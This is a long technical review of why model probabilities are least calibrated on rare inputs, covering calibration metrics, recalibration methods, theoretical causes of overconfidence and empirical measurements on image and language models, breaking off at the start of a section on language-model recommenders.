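# Calibration where data are sparse: why predicted probabilities are least reliable on rare inputs

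## What calibration means and what makes a region sparse

A model's predicted probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the predicted outcomes happen. For example, of all the events to which the model assigns a probability of 80%, about 80% happen. The outcome may be an event in the world, as when a medical risk score gives a patient a 12% chance of a heart attack within ten years. It may also be that the model's own answer is correct, as when an image classifier assigns 95% to its answer that a photograph shows a heron. In this second case, the predicted probability is called confidence. A model is overconfident if its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident if its confidence is lower.

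Poor calibration does harm even in a model that ranks cases well. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, using a validation study of 2 million British patients. The models separate high-risk from low-risk patients about equally well, but NICE Framingham overestimates risk and QRISK2-2011 does not. If doctors treated every man aged 35 to 74 with a predicted risk above 20%, they would treat 110 of every 1,000 using QRISK2-2011 and 206 of every 1,000 using NICE Framingham.

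Calibration concerns frequencies, so it needs repeated cases. When a kind of input is rare, the model has few examples to learn from and evaluators have few labelled examples to test it on. The usual measures also average over all inputs, so errors on rare ones have little effect on the result.

### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if, at every confidence level p, the share of correct predictions is p. Out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, for example, we expect 80 to be correct. No finite data set can test this exactly, because confidence varies continuously and hardly any two predictions share the same value. In practice, researchers group predictions of similar confidence into bins and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots each bin's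 accuracy against its confidence, and for a calibrated model the points lie on the diagonal.

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, which fall into three bins:

| Average confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 0.90 | 50 | 43 | 0.86 | 0.04 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number, the average gap over the bins, where each bin counts in proportion to its size:

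ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy − confidence| = 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.04

Confidence differs from accuracy by four percentage points on average. The largest gap, ten percentage points, is in the bin with the fewest predictions. A reader couldn't tell this from a reliability diagram, because it doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds.

*V-ECE* (2026) notes that the ECE estimate is biased, tends to be too high, and does not converge to the true value as data accumulate. The user also has to choose the number of bins.

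### Three targets

The condition above is the weakest of three that one might want. Here f(x) is the probability that a model gives to some event on input x.

1. Calibration on average over all inputs. Among all inputs with f(x) = p, the event happens with frequency p.
2. Calibration within a region. The same holds among the inputs that have f(x) = p and also lie in a region R. A region is a set of inputs that belong together, such as patients over 90, questions on maritime law, or a neighbourhood in feature space (the space of numerical features in which a model represents its inputs).
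3. Correctness at each single input. f(x) equals the true probability of the event given x.

A model that meets the third target meets the other two, because averages of correct probabilities are correct, but the reverse does not hold. A model that gives every patient the overall event rate is calibrated on average but useless for telling one patient from another. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives a less trivial example. A calibrated cancer model gives a group of people a probability of 0.6, and 60% of them have cancer. Yet the group may consist of two equal subgroups, one in which everybody has cancer and another in which 20% do, so 0.6 is wrong for every person in the group. Perez-Lebel and his co-authors study the loss that comes from this spread of true probabilities among inputs with the same score. It is called the grouping loss, and it is separate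 from the loss due to miscalibration.

The third target cannot be measured directly. Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, define the pointwise calibration error as the distance between the model's confidence at x and the true probability that its answer at x is correct. A single labelled example shows only whether the answer was correct, not how likely it was to be correct. Estimating the error therefore requires pooling examples, and a low ECE over the pool does not imply a small error at any particular point.

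In medical statistics, Van Calster and colleagues describe a similar hierarchy with four levels. Mean calibration requires the average predicted risk to match the overall event rate, and weak calibration also requires that the risks be neither too extreme nor too modest overall. Moderate calibration, the first target above, means that among patients with an estimated risk of 10%, 10 in 100 have the event. Strong calibration requires the right risk for every combination of predictor values, which they call utopic. Perez-Lebel and colleagues likewise treat guarantees for individual inputs as impossible in general, which leaves the middle target, calibration within regions, as the ambitious but possible one. Multicalibration is a version of this target that requires calibration within every group of a specified collection at once.

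Another version does not use named groups. Barbera, Perini and colleagues (2025), in *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance*, call a model locally calibrated if its predicted probabilities at each input are close to a weighted average of the labels around that input, with nearer labels weighted more heavily. A bandwidth sets the size of this neighborhood. Where data are sparse, the average must use either very few labels or distant ones, so the difficulty with single inputs remains in a milder form.

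### Recalibration maps

The usual remedy for a miscalibrated model is recalibration, which means using labelled examples kept out of training (the calibration set) to fit a map from the model's scores to better probabilities. Guo and colleagues describe the four common maps.

Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a single positive number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. The temperature is chosen to maximize the likelihood of the calibration labels. A temperature above 1 moves the class probabilities closer together but keeps the classes in the same order, so the model's accuracy doesn't change.

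Platt scaling fits a logistic regression with the raw score as its only predictor. Its two parameters can shift and stretch the scores.

Histogram binning sorts the calibration examples into bins by predicted probability and replaces every prediction in a bin with the event's frequency in that bin. The user fixes the bin edges beforehand, usually so that the bins have equal width or hold equal numbers of examples.

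Isotonic regression fits the bin edges and bin values together by least squares, requiring only that the corrected probability never decrease as the score increases.

These maps can work very well on average. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. But all four maps use only the score. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) points out that such methods treat all inputs with the same confidence as interchangeable. Two inputs with the same scores get the same probability, even if one comes from a dense region of the training data and the other from a region with only three examples.

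### Measuring sparseness

A sparse region holds few training examples or few calibration examples. The number it holds depends on the region mass, which is the share of all inputs that fall in the region, and on the size of the data set. A region with 1% of the mass contributes about ten examples to a calibration set of 1,000 and about 10,000 to a set of a million. A region can have many training examples but few calibration examples. In the ImageNet experiments of Guo and his co-authors, each of the 1,000 classes of photograph had, on average, about 1,300 training images and 25 validation images.

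Statisticians also use "sparse" in a stricter sense. Ebrahim (2026), in *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms...*, calls data sparse when nearly every combination of predictor values occurs only once. If four patients share the same values and three have the event, the observed frequency is 3 in 4. If their values are instead 1.5, 1.6, 2.3 and 2.4, each value has only one patient, so there is no group in which to calculate a frequency. A single continuous predictor, such as age or weight, is usually enough to make data sparse in this sense. Even the most common inputs are then sparse, and someone has to decide which ones to group together before calculating frequencies.

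The simplest way to measure sparseness is to count the examples in a region. This works when the data record which region each example belongs to, such as its class, hospital or language. Otherwise, one can estimate density. The nearest-neighbour estimate, which *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) describes, finds the distance from an input x to its k-th nearest neighbour among n examples, then divides k by n times the volume of the ball with that radius. With 1,000 examples, two features and k = 10, the density is about 0.32 if the tenth neighbour is at distance 0.1, and about 0.08 if it is at distance 0.2. With 20 features, the same doubling of distance divides the density by about a million, which is one reason to work with logarithms. Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues use log-density in *Beyond Confidence* (2023). They fit a bell-shaped distribution to each class in the network's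 last layer of features before the output, and call an input atypical if its log-density is low under every class. For language models, they use the log-probability that the model assigns to the prompt.

A third option is to use the distances directly, without estimating a density. *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks* (Xiong, Deng and colleagues, 2023) averages the distance from an input to its ten nearest neighbours in the held-out validation set, again in last-layer features, and converts the result to a "proximity" between 0 (isolated) and 1 (crowded). *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios* (2023) uses the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour in several layers of the network.

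Whether an input lies in a sparse region, as measured by density or distance, depends on the features used to represent it. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that changing the coordinates of the inputs, without losing any information, can reverse which of two points has the higher density. Under weak assumptions, there are even coordinates in which every input has the same density. Counts don't have this weakness, because a region that holds 1% of inputs still contains the same inputs after the change.

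### Rare inputs, rare outcomes and foreign inputs

Rare inputs are easy to confuse with rare outcomes. When a handful of a bank's millions of ordinary card payments turn out to be fraudulent, the outcome is rare but the inputs are not. The two often occur together when the outcome is a class with its own typical appearance, such as an uncommon tumour, because having few cases of the class then means having few examples in its part of feature space. Yuksekgonul and colleagues measure the rarity of the input and the class separately.

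A model's confidence can be low because an input is ambiguous or because the training data contain little like it. For example, a picture that could pass for either a hog or a comic book resembles many training images, and low confidence is the correct response to it. An origami hog also gets low confidence, but because nothing similar appeared in training, the confidence score itself is unreliable.

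The hardest distinction to make in practice is between rare inputs and inputs from outside the training distribution. *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines an outside input as one that does not come from the training distribution and whose true label is not among the training labels. Collecting more data from the same source would eventually fill in a rare region but would never supply examples of an outside input. Feng, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning*, describe models that mistake members of rare classes for outside inputs and assign outside inputs to common classes. Distance alone is not enough to tell the two apart, since a legitimate input in a thinly sampled region is also far from its neighbours. *LEAP* (2026), a system for finding anomalies in time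 series, partly corrects for this by dividing the distance by a figure that accounts for how widely spaced the nearby known examples are.

### How an average hides a sparse region

One way the ECE can hide miscalibration in a sparse region is by diluting it. Suppose 100 of 10,000 test predictions come from such a region, and the model is 90% confident on all 100 but gets 60 right, a gap of 0.30. The region adds at most 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003 to the ECE, and less if opposite errors elsewhere in the same bin offset it. Removing a fault of this size would lower the 1.26% ECE that remained after temperature scaling on CIFAR-100 to 0.96% at best. Looking at the worst bin instead of the average doesn't help, because the bins group predictions by confidence, not by region. If the bin holds 2,000 predictions, the region shifts its gap by 0.015.

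A group's small share of the test set does not reduce the error for its members. Xiong and colleagues imagine a dark-skinned patient from a group underrepresented in the data. The patient has a 40% risk of skin cancer, but the model predicts with 98% confidence that the patient is free of cancer. That implies a risk of 2%, a gap of 0.38 from the true risk.

The other way is cancellation, which can hide miscalibration in regions of any size. In an example that Xiong and colleagues construct, half of all inputs lie in a low-proximity region where the model's answers are right with probability 0.5, and the other half lie in a high-proximity region where they are right with probability 0.9. The model gives every answer a confidence of 0.7, which equals its overall accuracy, so the ECE is exactly 0 even though the model is overconfident by 0.2 in the low-proximity half and underconfident by 0.2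 in the other. No recalibration map can fix this, because it must send 0.7 to a single number, and 0.7 is already the best one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar produced the same effect in simulated data with three clusters, whose true log-odds differed from the model's by −1, 0 or +1. Where the model predicted 0.5, the true probabilities were about 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73, yet the reliability diagram for the whole data set looked nearly perfect.

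To expose this, Xiong and colleagues propose the proximity-informed expected calibration error (PIECE). It measures the gap between accuracy and confidence separately for each combination of confidence and proximity, then averages the absolute gaps. In their example, PIECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. They prove that PIECE is never smaller than ECE, because an average of absolute gaps cannot be smaller than the absolute value of the average gap. The example is artificial, but its errors run in the same direction as those they found in most of the 504 image classifiers they tested.

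PIECE addresses cancellation between sparse and dense inputs but has two limitations. It still weights by probability mass, so the earlier 1% region adds at most 0.003 to it. It also groups inputs by how isolated they are rather than where they are, which Barbera and colleagues criticise in density-based approaches. If the two halves of the example had the same proximity but lay in opposite corners of feature space, PIECE would fall back to 0 even though every error remained. Detecting the gap would then require computing it separately in each region, using only the labelled examples there.

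## Why models misjudge probabilities where training data are thin

Predicted probabilities tend to be too extreme where training data are thin, although they can also be too moderate. This happens because of how models learn from small samples, and some of the causes affect even a model of exactly the right form.

### Noise alone produces overconfidence

Every fitted model has estimation error, and the error is larger where there are fewer examples. Even if the model's estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, its predictions are not calibrated.

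The effect is easiest to see in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are 0 for a probability of 0.5 and about 2 for a probability of 0.88. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns log-odds back into probabilities. Suppose the true log-odds follow a standard normal distribution across inputs, and the model's estimate equals the true value plus independent normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation s.

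Now take all inputs for which the estimate is 2. True log-odds above 2 are rare (about 2% of inputs) and values near 1 are common. An estimate of 2 is therefore more likely to be a lower value that noise has pushed up than a higher value that noise has pushed down. The standard formulas for normal variables give the true log-odds of these inputs a mean of 2/(1 + s²) and a variance of s²/(1 + s²). Averaging σ over that distribution gives the event frequency:

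| Noise s | Mean true log-odds | Predicted probability | Event frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.83 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.25 |

Most of the gap in the second row comes from the lower mean, since σ(0.62) is 0.65. The other two percentage points arise because σ flattens at high values, so averaging over a spread of log-odds gives a result closer to 0.5. The same happens for negative estimates. At an estimate of −2, the model predicts 0.12, but the event happens 37% of the time.

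If the first row describes a dense region and the second a sparse one, no single temperature can correct the predictions in both, because the temperature required is about 1.1 in the dense region and 3.7 in the sparse one.

The size of the effect depends on how the true log-odds are distributed. If they were spread evenly over a very wide range, values just above 2 would be as common as values just below it, and the gap in the second row would fall from 0.25 to about 0.07. The example also assumes that the noise is independent of the true log-odds, which is not true of a method designed to shrink its estimates.

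### Even a correct model is overconfident

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) showed in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that a model can be overconfident even when it has the right form and few parameters relative to the amount of data. They studied logistic regression, which models the log-odds as a weighted sum of the features, on data generated by a logistic model, with many more examples than features. They fitted the weights by maximum likelihood, choosing those that make the observed labels most probable, with no penalty on large weights.

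In the limit where the number of features d and the number of examples n grow together, the event provably happens less often than predicted at every predicted probability above 0.5. The gap is roughly a constant times d/n. In simulations with 100 features, it grew as the number of examples fell from 10,000 to 400. If d stays fixed while n grows, classical theory implies that the gap is about as likely to be negative as positive.

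The mechanism is the one in the noise example. Write β* for the true weights, β̂ for the fitted weights and θ for the angle between them. If the features are independent standard normals, then among inputs with predicted probability u the true log-odds are normal, with

mean = (‖β*‖/‖β̂‖) · cos θ · ln(u/(1 − u)) and standard deviation = ‖β*‖ · sin θ.

With limited data, the fitted weights tend to be too large and point slightly in the wrong direction. Both errors bring the mean closer to 0. True weights of length 1 and fitted weights of length 1.8, 56 degrees apart, reproduce the second row of the table exactly.

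Yuksekgonul and colleagues extended the result to rare inputs. Their Theorem 3.1 makes these assumptions:

- The input X consists of d independent standard normal features, and the event has probability σ(β*·X).
- Maximum likelihood fits the weights to n independent examples, without a penalty.
- The length of β* and the ratio d/n are both sufficiently small, and n is sufficiently large.

The atypicality of an input x is ‖x‖²/2, which equals its negative log-density up to a constant. The theorem applies to predictions above 0.5, with inputs divided by atypicality into K equally probable groups. Under the theorem, predicted probability is on average at least as high as event frequency in every group, and the average gap is strictly larger in each more atypical group. The gap is also larger for smaller samples.

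The proof starts from the formula above. As d and n grow in proportion, the length of β̂ and the angle θ settle at fixed values, so the gap at each predicted probability u becomes approximately C(u) · d/n. The function C(u) is positive for u above 0.5 and increases until u reaches 0.73, where the log-odds are 1. The assumption of a short β* keeps most predictions within that range. The length of a normally distributed input is independent of its direction, so longer inputs have the same mix of directions as shorter ones, but their predicted log-odds β̂·x are further from 0. Atypical inputs therefore receive more extreme predictions, where the gap is wider.

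The theorem averages the model's overall gap at each predicted probability over the predictions that each group receives, so it does not establish that the more atypical of two inputs with the same confidence has the larger gap. Nor does it imply a large difference between groups. With 100 features, 90% of inputs have lengths between about 8.8 and 11.2, so the atypical ones are not much longer than the typical ones. The theorem also defines "atypical" as far from the centre of a single cloud of points, whereas real sparse regions may be small subgroups or gaps in the middle of the data.

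The overconfidence also depends on the logistic function. Bai and colleagues constructed another function for turning weighted sums into probabilities, and with it a correct model is slightly underconfident, but only for predictions between 0.50 and 0.51. They still found logistic regression overconfident on real photographs with 3,072 features, where neither the normal distribution nor the logistic model need hold.

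### Small counts give extreme frequencies

A decision tree sorts inputs into leaves by testing their features. Its predicted probability is usually the event's frequency among the training examples in the leaf. In *Tree Induction for Probability-Based Ranking*, Provost and Domingos (2003) point out a problem with this estimate. If a leaf has five training examples, all positive, every later input that reaches it gets a probability of 1.0.

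With two examples and a true rate of 0.8, the leaf cannot give the right answer at all. The possible results are as follows, with the Laplace correction in the last column:

| Events in the leaf | Chance of this result | Raw frequency | With Laplace correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 64% | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 1 of 2 | 32% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 of 2 | 4% | 0 | 0.25 |

The raw frequency averages 0.8 over many such leaves, so it is unbiased. Yet in 64% of them, the model predicts a probability of 1 for an outcome that occurs only 80% of the time.

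The Laplace correction replaces k/N, the share of the leaf's N examples that belong to a class, with (k + 1)/(N + C), where C is the number of classes. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary example of each class. In this leaf, the correction never gives 0 or 1, and it cuts the mean squared error from 0.080 to about 0.043. But it also biases the predictions, lowering their average from 0.8 to 0.65. With a hundred times as many examples, the correction would hardly matter, since 160 events in 200 would give 0.797 instead of 0.8.

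Provost and Domingos note that the Laplace correction pulls every class towards a probability of 1/C, where C is the number of classes, and that this may not suit every problem. It does not suit a problem with 100 classes and small leaves. If a leaf has only two examples, both of the same class, the correction gives that class a probability of 3/102, or about 3%, while the raw frequency is 100%.

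In real trees, extreme frequencies are even more common than 64%, which would be the figure if the two examples landed in the leaf by chance. Tree-building algorithms choose splits because they separate the classes in the training data. Finer leaves can reduce the grouping loss, but each leaf then has fewer examples from which to estimate its frequency. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Random Forest Calibration*, show this trade-off in a small constructed example, using the Brier score (the squared distance between predicted probabilities and outcomes, so lower is better). A tree with no splits has an expected score of 0.50. One split lowers it to 0.38, but splitting until every leaf is pure raises it to 0.75. Miscalibration contributes 0.005 to the score after one split and 0.29 after splitting to purity.

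A random forest averages many trees, each grown on a random resample of the training data, which makes extreme predictions less extreme but doesn't eliminate them. In *Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation*, Barreñada, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) mapped a forest's predictions for patients with ovarian tumours. The predicted probability of each tumour type peaked around the training patients who had it. Where many such patients were close together, the peaks merged into a broad area of raised risk, while isolated patients produced isolated spikes. In the test data, cases in these sparse areas tended to fall away from the spikes. The researchers suggest that such spikes often do little harm to the ranking of new patients, because few new patients land on one. Those who do get a probability based on very little data.

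Logistic regression can fail in the same way. If a feature appears in only three training examples and the event occurred in all three, maximum likelihood pushes that feature's weight towards infinity, and the predicted probability for the next input with that feature goes to 1.

### Errors in a rare region cost little during training

Training usually minimises a plain average of the loss over the training examples, as in the logistic regression of Bai and his colleagues, so it dilutes errors in a rare region just as the ECE does. Suppose again that a region holds 1% of the examples, and that the model predicts 0.9 there while the event happens 60% of the time. The log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome) is then 0.31 higher per example in that region than with the correct prediction, which adds only 0.003 to the average over all examples. If the true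 rate elsewhere is 0.9, predicting 0.875 for those other examples raises the average by the same amount. Minimising the loss would therefore leave an error of 30 percentage points on the rare inputs if removing it meant an error of slightly more than 2.5 points on the others.

This trade-off arises only when the same parameters serve both common and rare inputs. If some parameters affected only the rare region, the model could fit them to that region's examples without fitting worse elsewhere, and the region's small weight would not change the best fit. But those parameters would be estimated from only a few labels, which brings back the noise and the extreme frequencies. Flexible models therefore tend to overfit rare regions, with a wider gap between training and test performance there, while rigid models tend to apply to rare inputs whatever holds for common ones.

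Giving rare examples more weight in the loss shifts the balance toward fitting them and away from fitting common ones, but it adds no information. If a region has ten labels, counting each one ten times makes the model follow those ten labels more closely, including their noise.

### Predictions continue past the edge of the data

A model must also give a prediction where it has no training examples, and that prediction depends largely on how its fitted function extends beyond the data.

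Many neural networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many pieces and computes a linear function, plus a constant, on each. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that any straight line outwards from the origin eventually enters one piece and stays in it. From there on, the score of each class changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes have exactly the same rates, the gap between the highest score and the others grows without limit in almost every direction, and the network's confidence in the highest-scoring class approaches 1.

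For example, suppose the leading class gains 0.4 in log-odds per unit of distance. Its confidence is 0.88 at distance 5, 0.98 at distance 10 and 0.9997 at distance 20. Temperature scaling with a temperature of 2 halves the log-odds everywhere, so the model still reaches each of these confidence levels, but at twice the distance. Hein and his co-authors point out that rescaling the scores cannot remove the problem.

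Some models don't behave this way. Hein's team proved that networks built from radial basis functions, which fall to 0 with distance from each training example, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data. A ReLU network can also learn to be less confident there. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class designed to dominate the original ones far from the training data.

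Trees and forests also extrapolate beyond the training data, but their predictions there are constant. Dey, LeVine and colleagues (2022), in *Deep discriminative to kernel generative modeling*, attribute forests' overconfidence on distant inputs to their outermost leaves, which extend without limit, and propose replacing the constants with kernels that fade with distance. If a tree has a leaf for patients over 88, and all four training patients in it had the event, it gives a probability of 1.0 at both age 89 and age 110. Unlike a ReLU network's confidence, the tree's doesn't grow with distance, but it doesn't fall either.

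How much this matters for rare inputs depends on how far they lie from the training data. The theorem on ReLU networks concerns inputs arbitrarily far away, and Hein and colleagues note that it does not apply directly to images because pixel values have a fixed range. Many distant inputs also come from outside the training distribution. A rare but legitimate input usually lies closer, just past the edge of the data or in a gap between clusters. The model still makes its prediction using functions fitted mostly to other inputs. This can work well, for example if risk keeps rising with age and the model extends that trend. But the training data contain little evidence of whether the fitted functions remain accurate for these inputs.

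### Regularisation pulls the other way

Most training includes some regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, which keeps predictions moderate. The discussion so far has assumed none. *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to logistic regression, where w are the weights, and derives how the model's calibration depends on λ, label noise and the number of examples. A suitable λ reduces overconfidence, but too large a λ causes underconfidence. Bai and his co-authors caution that the regularisation strength with the best accuracy may not give the best calibration.

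The same λ also has a stronger effect in rare regions. Suppose a model predicts 0.5 by default and has one weight that applies only in region R, where the event happens 88% of the time. With λ = 0.01, minimising the penalised loss gives a prediction of 0.85 in R if R holds half of the examples, but 0.58 if it holds 1%. A given weight incurs the same penalty in both cases, but fitting R badly adds fifty times less to the loss when R holds 1% of the examples. A larger training set would not help if λ and R's share of the examples stayed the same.

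Regularisation that pulls predictions towards the overall rate can make a model either underconfident or overconfident on rare inputs. Suppose the event occurs in 10% of all inputs. If a rare region's true rate is 2% and regularisation raises the prediction from 2% to 8%, the model is 92% confident that the event will not happen but is right 98% of the time, so it is underconfident. If the region's true rate is 40% and regularisation holds the prediction at 15%, the model is 85% confident that the event will not happen but is right only 60% of the time, so stronger regularisation has made it overconfident.

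Random forests can be overconfident or underconfident. Barreñada and colleagues simulated 192 combinations of data and settings and measured the calibration slope, which is the factor by which the predicted log-odds should be multiplied to match the outcomes. The median slope in test data ranged from 0.45 to 2.34. Ignoring any overall shift, a prediction of 0.88 corresponds to an event frequency of about 0.71 at the lowest slope and 0.99 at the highest. Requiring more examples per leaf tended to raise the slope. More training data also tended to raise it, but did not bring it to 1. Forests that were already underconfident after training on 200 examples were more so after 4,000.

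### When a Bayesian prediction is calibrated

Bayesian methods are meant to moderate predictions by the right amount in each region. They begin with a prior, a probability distribution over the model's parameters, and update it with the training data. Maroñas, Paredes and Ramos (2019), in *Calibration of Deep Probabilistic Models with Decoupled Bayesian Neural Networks*, contrast this with the usual practice of predicting from the single best-fitting setting of the parameters. A Bayesian prediction averages over all settings, each weighted by how plausible it is given the data. The plausible settings give similar predictions where data are dense but can differ widely where data are sparse, and when they differ, the average is less extreme.

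In the noise example, a Bayesian who knows that the true log-odds follow a standard normal and that the noise has standard deviation 1.5 would predict 0.63 from an estimate of 2, which is exactly the event frequency. With a noise standard deviation of 0.3, the same Bayesian would predict 0.86. If the true parameters are drawn from the prior and the model of how labels arise is correct, the Bayesian prediction is the probability of the event given everything observed. It is therefore calibrated in every region, however few examples the region holds. Clarté and colleagues prove calibration for the optimal Bayesian classifier in their setting, but note the drawback that one must know the noise level and the other details of the process that generated the data.

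A wrong prior does the most damage where data are thin. Here are the predictions at an estimate of 2 when the Bayesian assumes a normal prior with mean 0 but possibly the wrong standard deviation:

| Assumed standard deviation | Dense region (noise 0.3) | Sparse region (noise 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

If the prior is too wide, the prediction for the dense region barely changes, but the model becomes overconfident by 0.14 in the sparse region. If the prior is too narrow, the model becomes underconfident in both regions, and more so in the sparse one.

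The prior can also have the wrong centre. Suppose the true log-odds follow a standard normal in the population as a whole but are centred on −1 in some subgroup. For a case in that subgroup with an estimate of 2, a Bayesian who uses the population's prior predicts 0.86 with the smaller noise, and the event happens 85% of the time. With the larger noise the prediction is 0.63, but the event happens only 48% of the time. The prior is likely to be wrong in this way for a rare subgroup, which may differ from the population in ways that nobody has had enough data to notice.

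Even the correct prior guarantees calibration only on average over the cases it describes. For two classes, for example, the Laplace correction is the Bayesian estimate under a prior that treats all rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If the true rates of a tree's leaves are spread evenly over that range, then leaves with two events in two examples have an average true rate of 0.75, which matches the corrected estimate. But the true rate in a particular leaf may be 0.4 or 0.99.

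Choosing a prior is even harder for neural networks. A prior over millions of weights implies a distribution of event rates in each sparse region, but that distribution is difficult to work out. Maroñas and colleagues list prior selection among the main criticisms of Bayesian methods in deep learning. A sparse region also has too few labels to check the prior well. Partial pooling addresses this by estimating the prior from other regions, which helps only to the extent that the sparse region resembles them.

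## What has been measured on rare inputs

Most measurements agree with the theory that models tend to be overconfident on rare inputs. In both image classifiers and language models, confidence usually falls less than accuracy as inputs become rarer, and sometimes it doesn't fall at all. Rare inputs are often difficult for other reasons too, so it is harder to tell how much of this overconfidence is due to rarity itself.

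### Unusual photographs and rare classes

In 2023, Xiong and colleagues tested 504 classifiers trained on ImageNet. For each classifier, they ranked photographs by proximity, their measure of how close an input is to its nearest neighbours, and compared the lowest 20% with the highest 20%.

Isolated photographs could simply be harder, which would not necessarily make confidence misleading, so the researchers compared photographs with similar confidence. They drew 10,000 high-proximity photographs at random and paired each with a low-proximity one of similar confidence, then repeated the process starting with low-proximity photographs. They dropped any pair whose confidences differed by more than 0.05. If a confidence of 0.8 corresponded to the same accuracy regardless of proximity, and likewise for other values, accuracy would be equal on both sides of these pairs.

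Accuracy differed significantly between low- and high-proximity photographs in over 80% of the classifiers, and in 72% after a correction for multiple tests. The classifiers were usually less accurate on the low-proximity photographs. Temperature scaling had no noticeable effect on this bias, and two more flexible recalibration maps did not remove it. More accurate classifiers tended to have a larger bias, especially transformers.

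The effect is therefore widespread, but these percentages don't show that it is large. With up to 20,000 pairs, a difference in accuracy of about one percentage point is enough to be statistically significant. The classifiers were also tested on the same photographs, so their results are not 504 independent confirmations.

Xiong and colleagues also found that the gap between training and validation accuracy was 31.67 percentage points for photographs at low proximity and 0.6 points for those at high proximity. This fits the earlier argument that flexible models overfit rare regions. Confidence fell as photographs became more isolated, but accuracy fell faster.

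Yuksekgonul and colleagues sorted the test inputs by atypicality, split them into five equal groups, and measured the ECE in each. Three of the models below classify images. RoBERTa is a text model, and its task, MNLI, is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

| Model and data | Most typical fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Most atypical fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.021 | 0.029 | 0.041 | 0.042 | 0.078 |
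| WideResNet28, CIFAR-10 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.142 |
| WideResNet28, CIFAR-100 | 0.007 | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.257 | 0.371 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 0.005 | 0.016 | 0.034 | 0.061 | 0.065 |

On CIFAR-10, nearly 90% of the total error comes from the most atypical fifth of inputs. Temperature scaling roughly halved the expected calibration error (ECE) on those inputs, from 0.142 to 0.073, but raised it from 0.003 to 0.009 on the most typical fifth.

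The ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues also plotted confidence minus accuracy for a smaller network, ResNet18. Among predictions with confidence between 0.66 and 0.94, the model was overconfident by 0.04 in the most typical fifth and by 0.35 in the most atypical fifth. At the lowest confidence levels, the gap hardly varied with typicality. But this test mixed ordinary ImageNet photographs with ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, toys and other renditions of the same kinds of objects. Many of the atypical images probably came from outside the training distribution, so 0.35 probably overstates the model's overconfidence on rare photographs from within it.

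The researchers also studied rare classes using ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which some classes have far fewer training examples than others. From the most common fifth of classes to the rarest fifth, the ECE rose from 0.019 to 0.324 and accuracy fell from 71.6% to 11.3%. On a smaller dataset, CIFAR10-LT, the ECE rose unevenly. It was 0.152 in the third group, 0.098 in the fourth and 0.244 in the rarest.

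These figures exaggerate the problem because they group images by true class, which is unknown when the model makes its prediction. Suppose that of 100 similar-looking bird photographs, 90 show a common species and ten show a rare one. A calibrated model would name the common species with 90% confidence every time. It would be right about all 90 common birds and wrong about all ten rare ones, so the rare species would show a gap of 0.90 even though the model is calibrated. The test set also has equal numbers of each class, unlike the training set, so probabilities that were correct for the training distribution would be too high for common classes on the test set.

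Results for Alpaca-7B, an early language model, were mixed. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on film reviews rose from 0.023 in the most typical quarter of inputs to 0.063 in the most atypical. On news articles, ECE was 0.180, 0.165, 0.169 and 0.202 across the four quarters, from most to least typical. On question classification, it peaked in the third quarter. For language models, atypicality grows with prompt length, so a long but ordinary review can count as atypical.

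### Obscure products

More recent work has tested language models on rare items that they have to name themselves. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, asked four language models to recommend ten items to each of about 300 users per catalogue, and to rate their confidence in each recommendation from 0 to 100. There were three catalogues: MovieLens (films), Yelp (local businesses) and Amazon's toys and games. A recommendation was a hit if the item existed in the catalogue, whether or not the user would have liked it.

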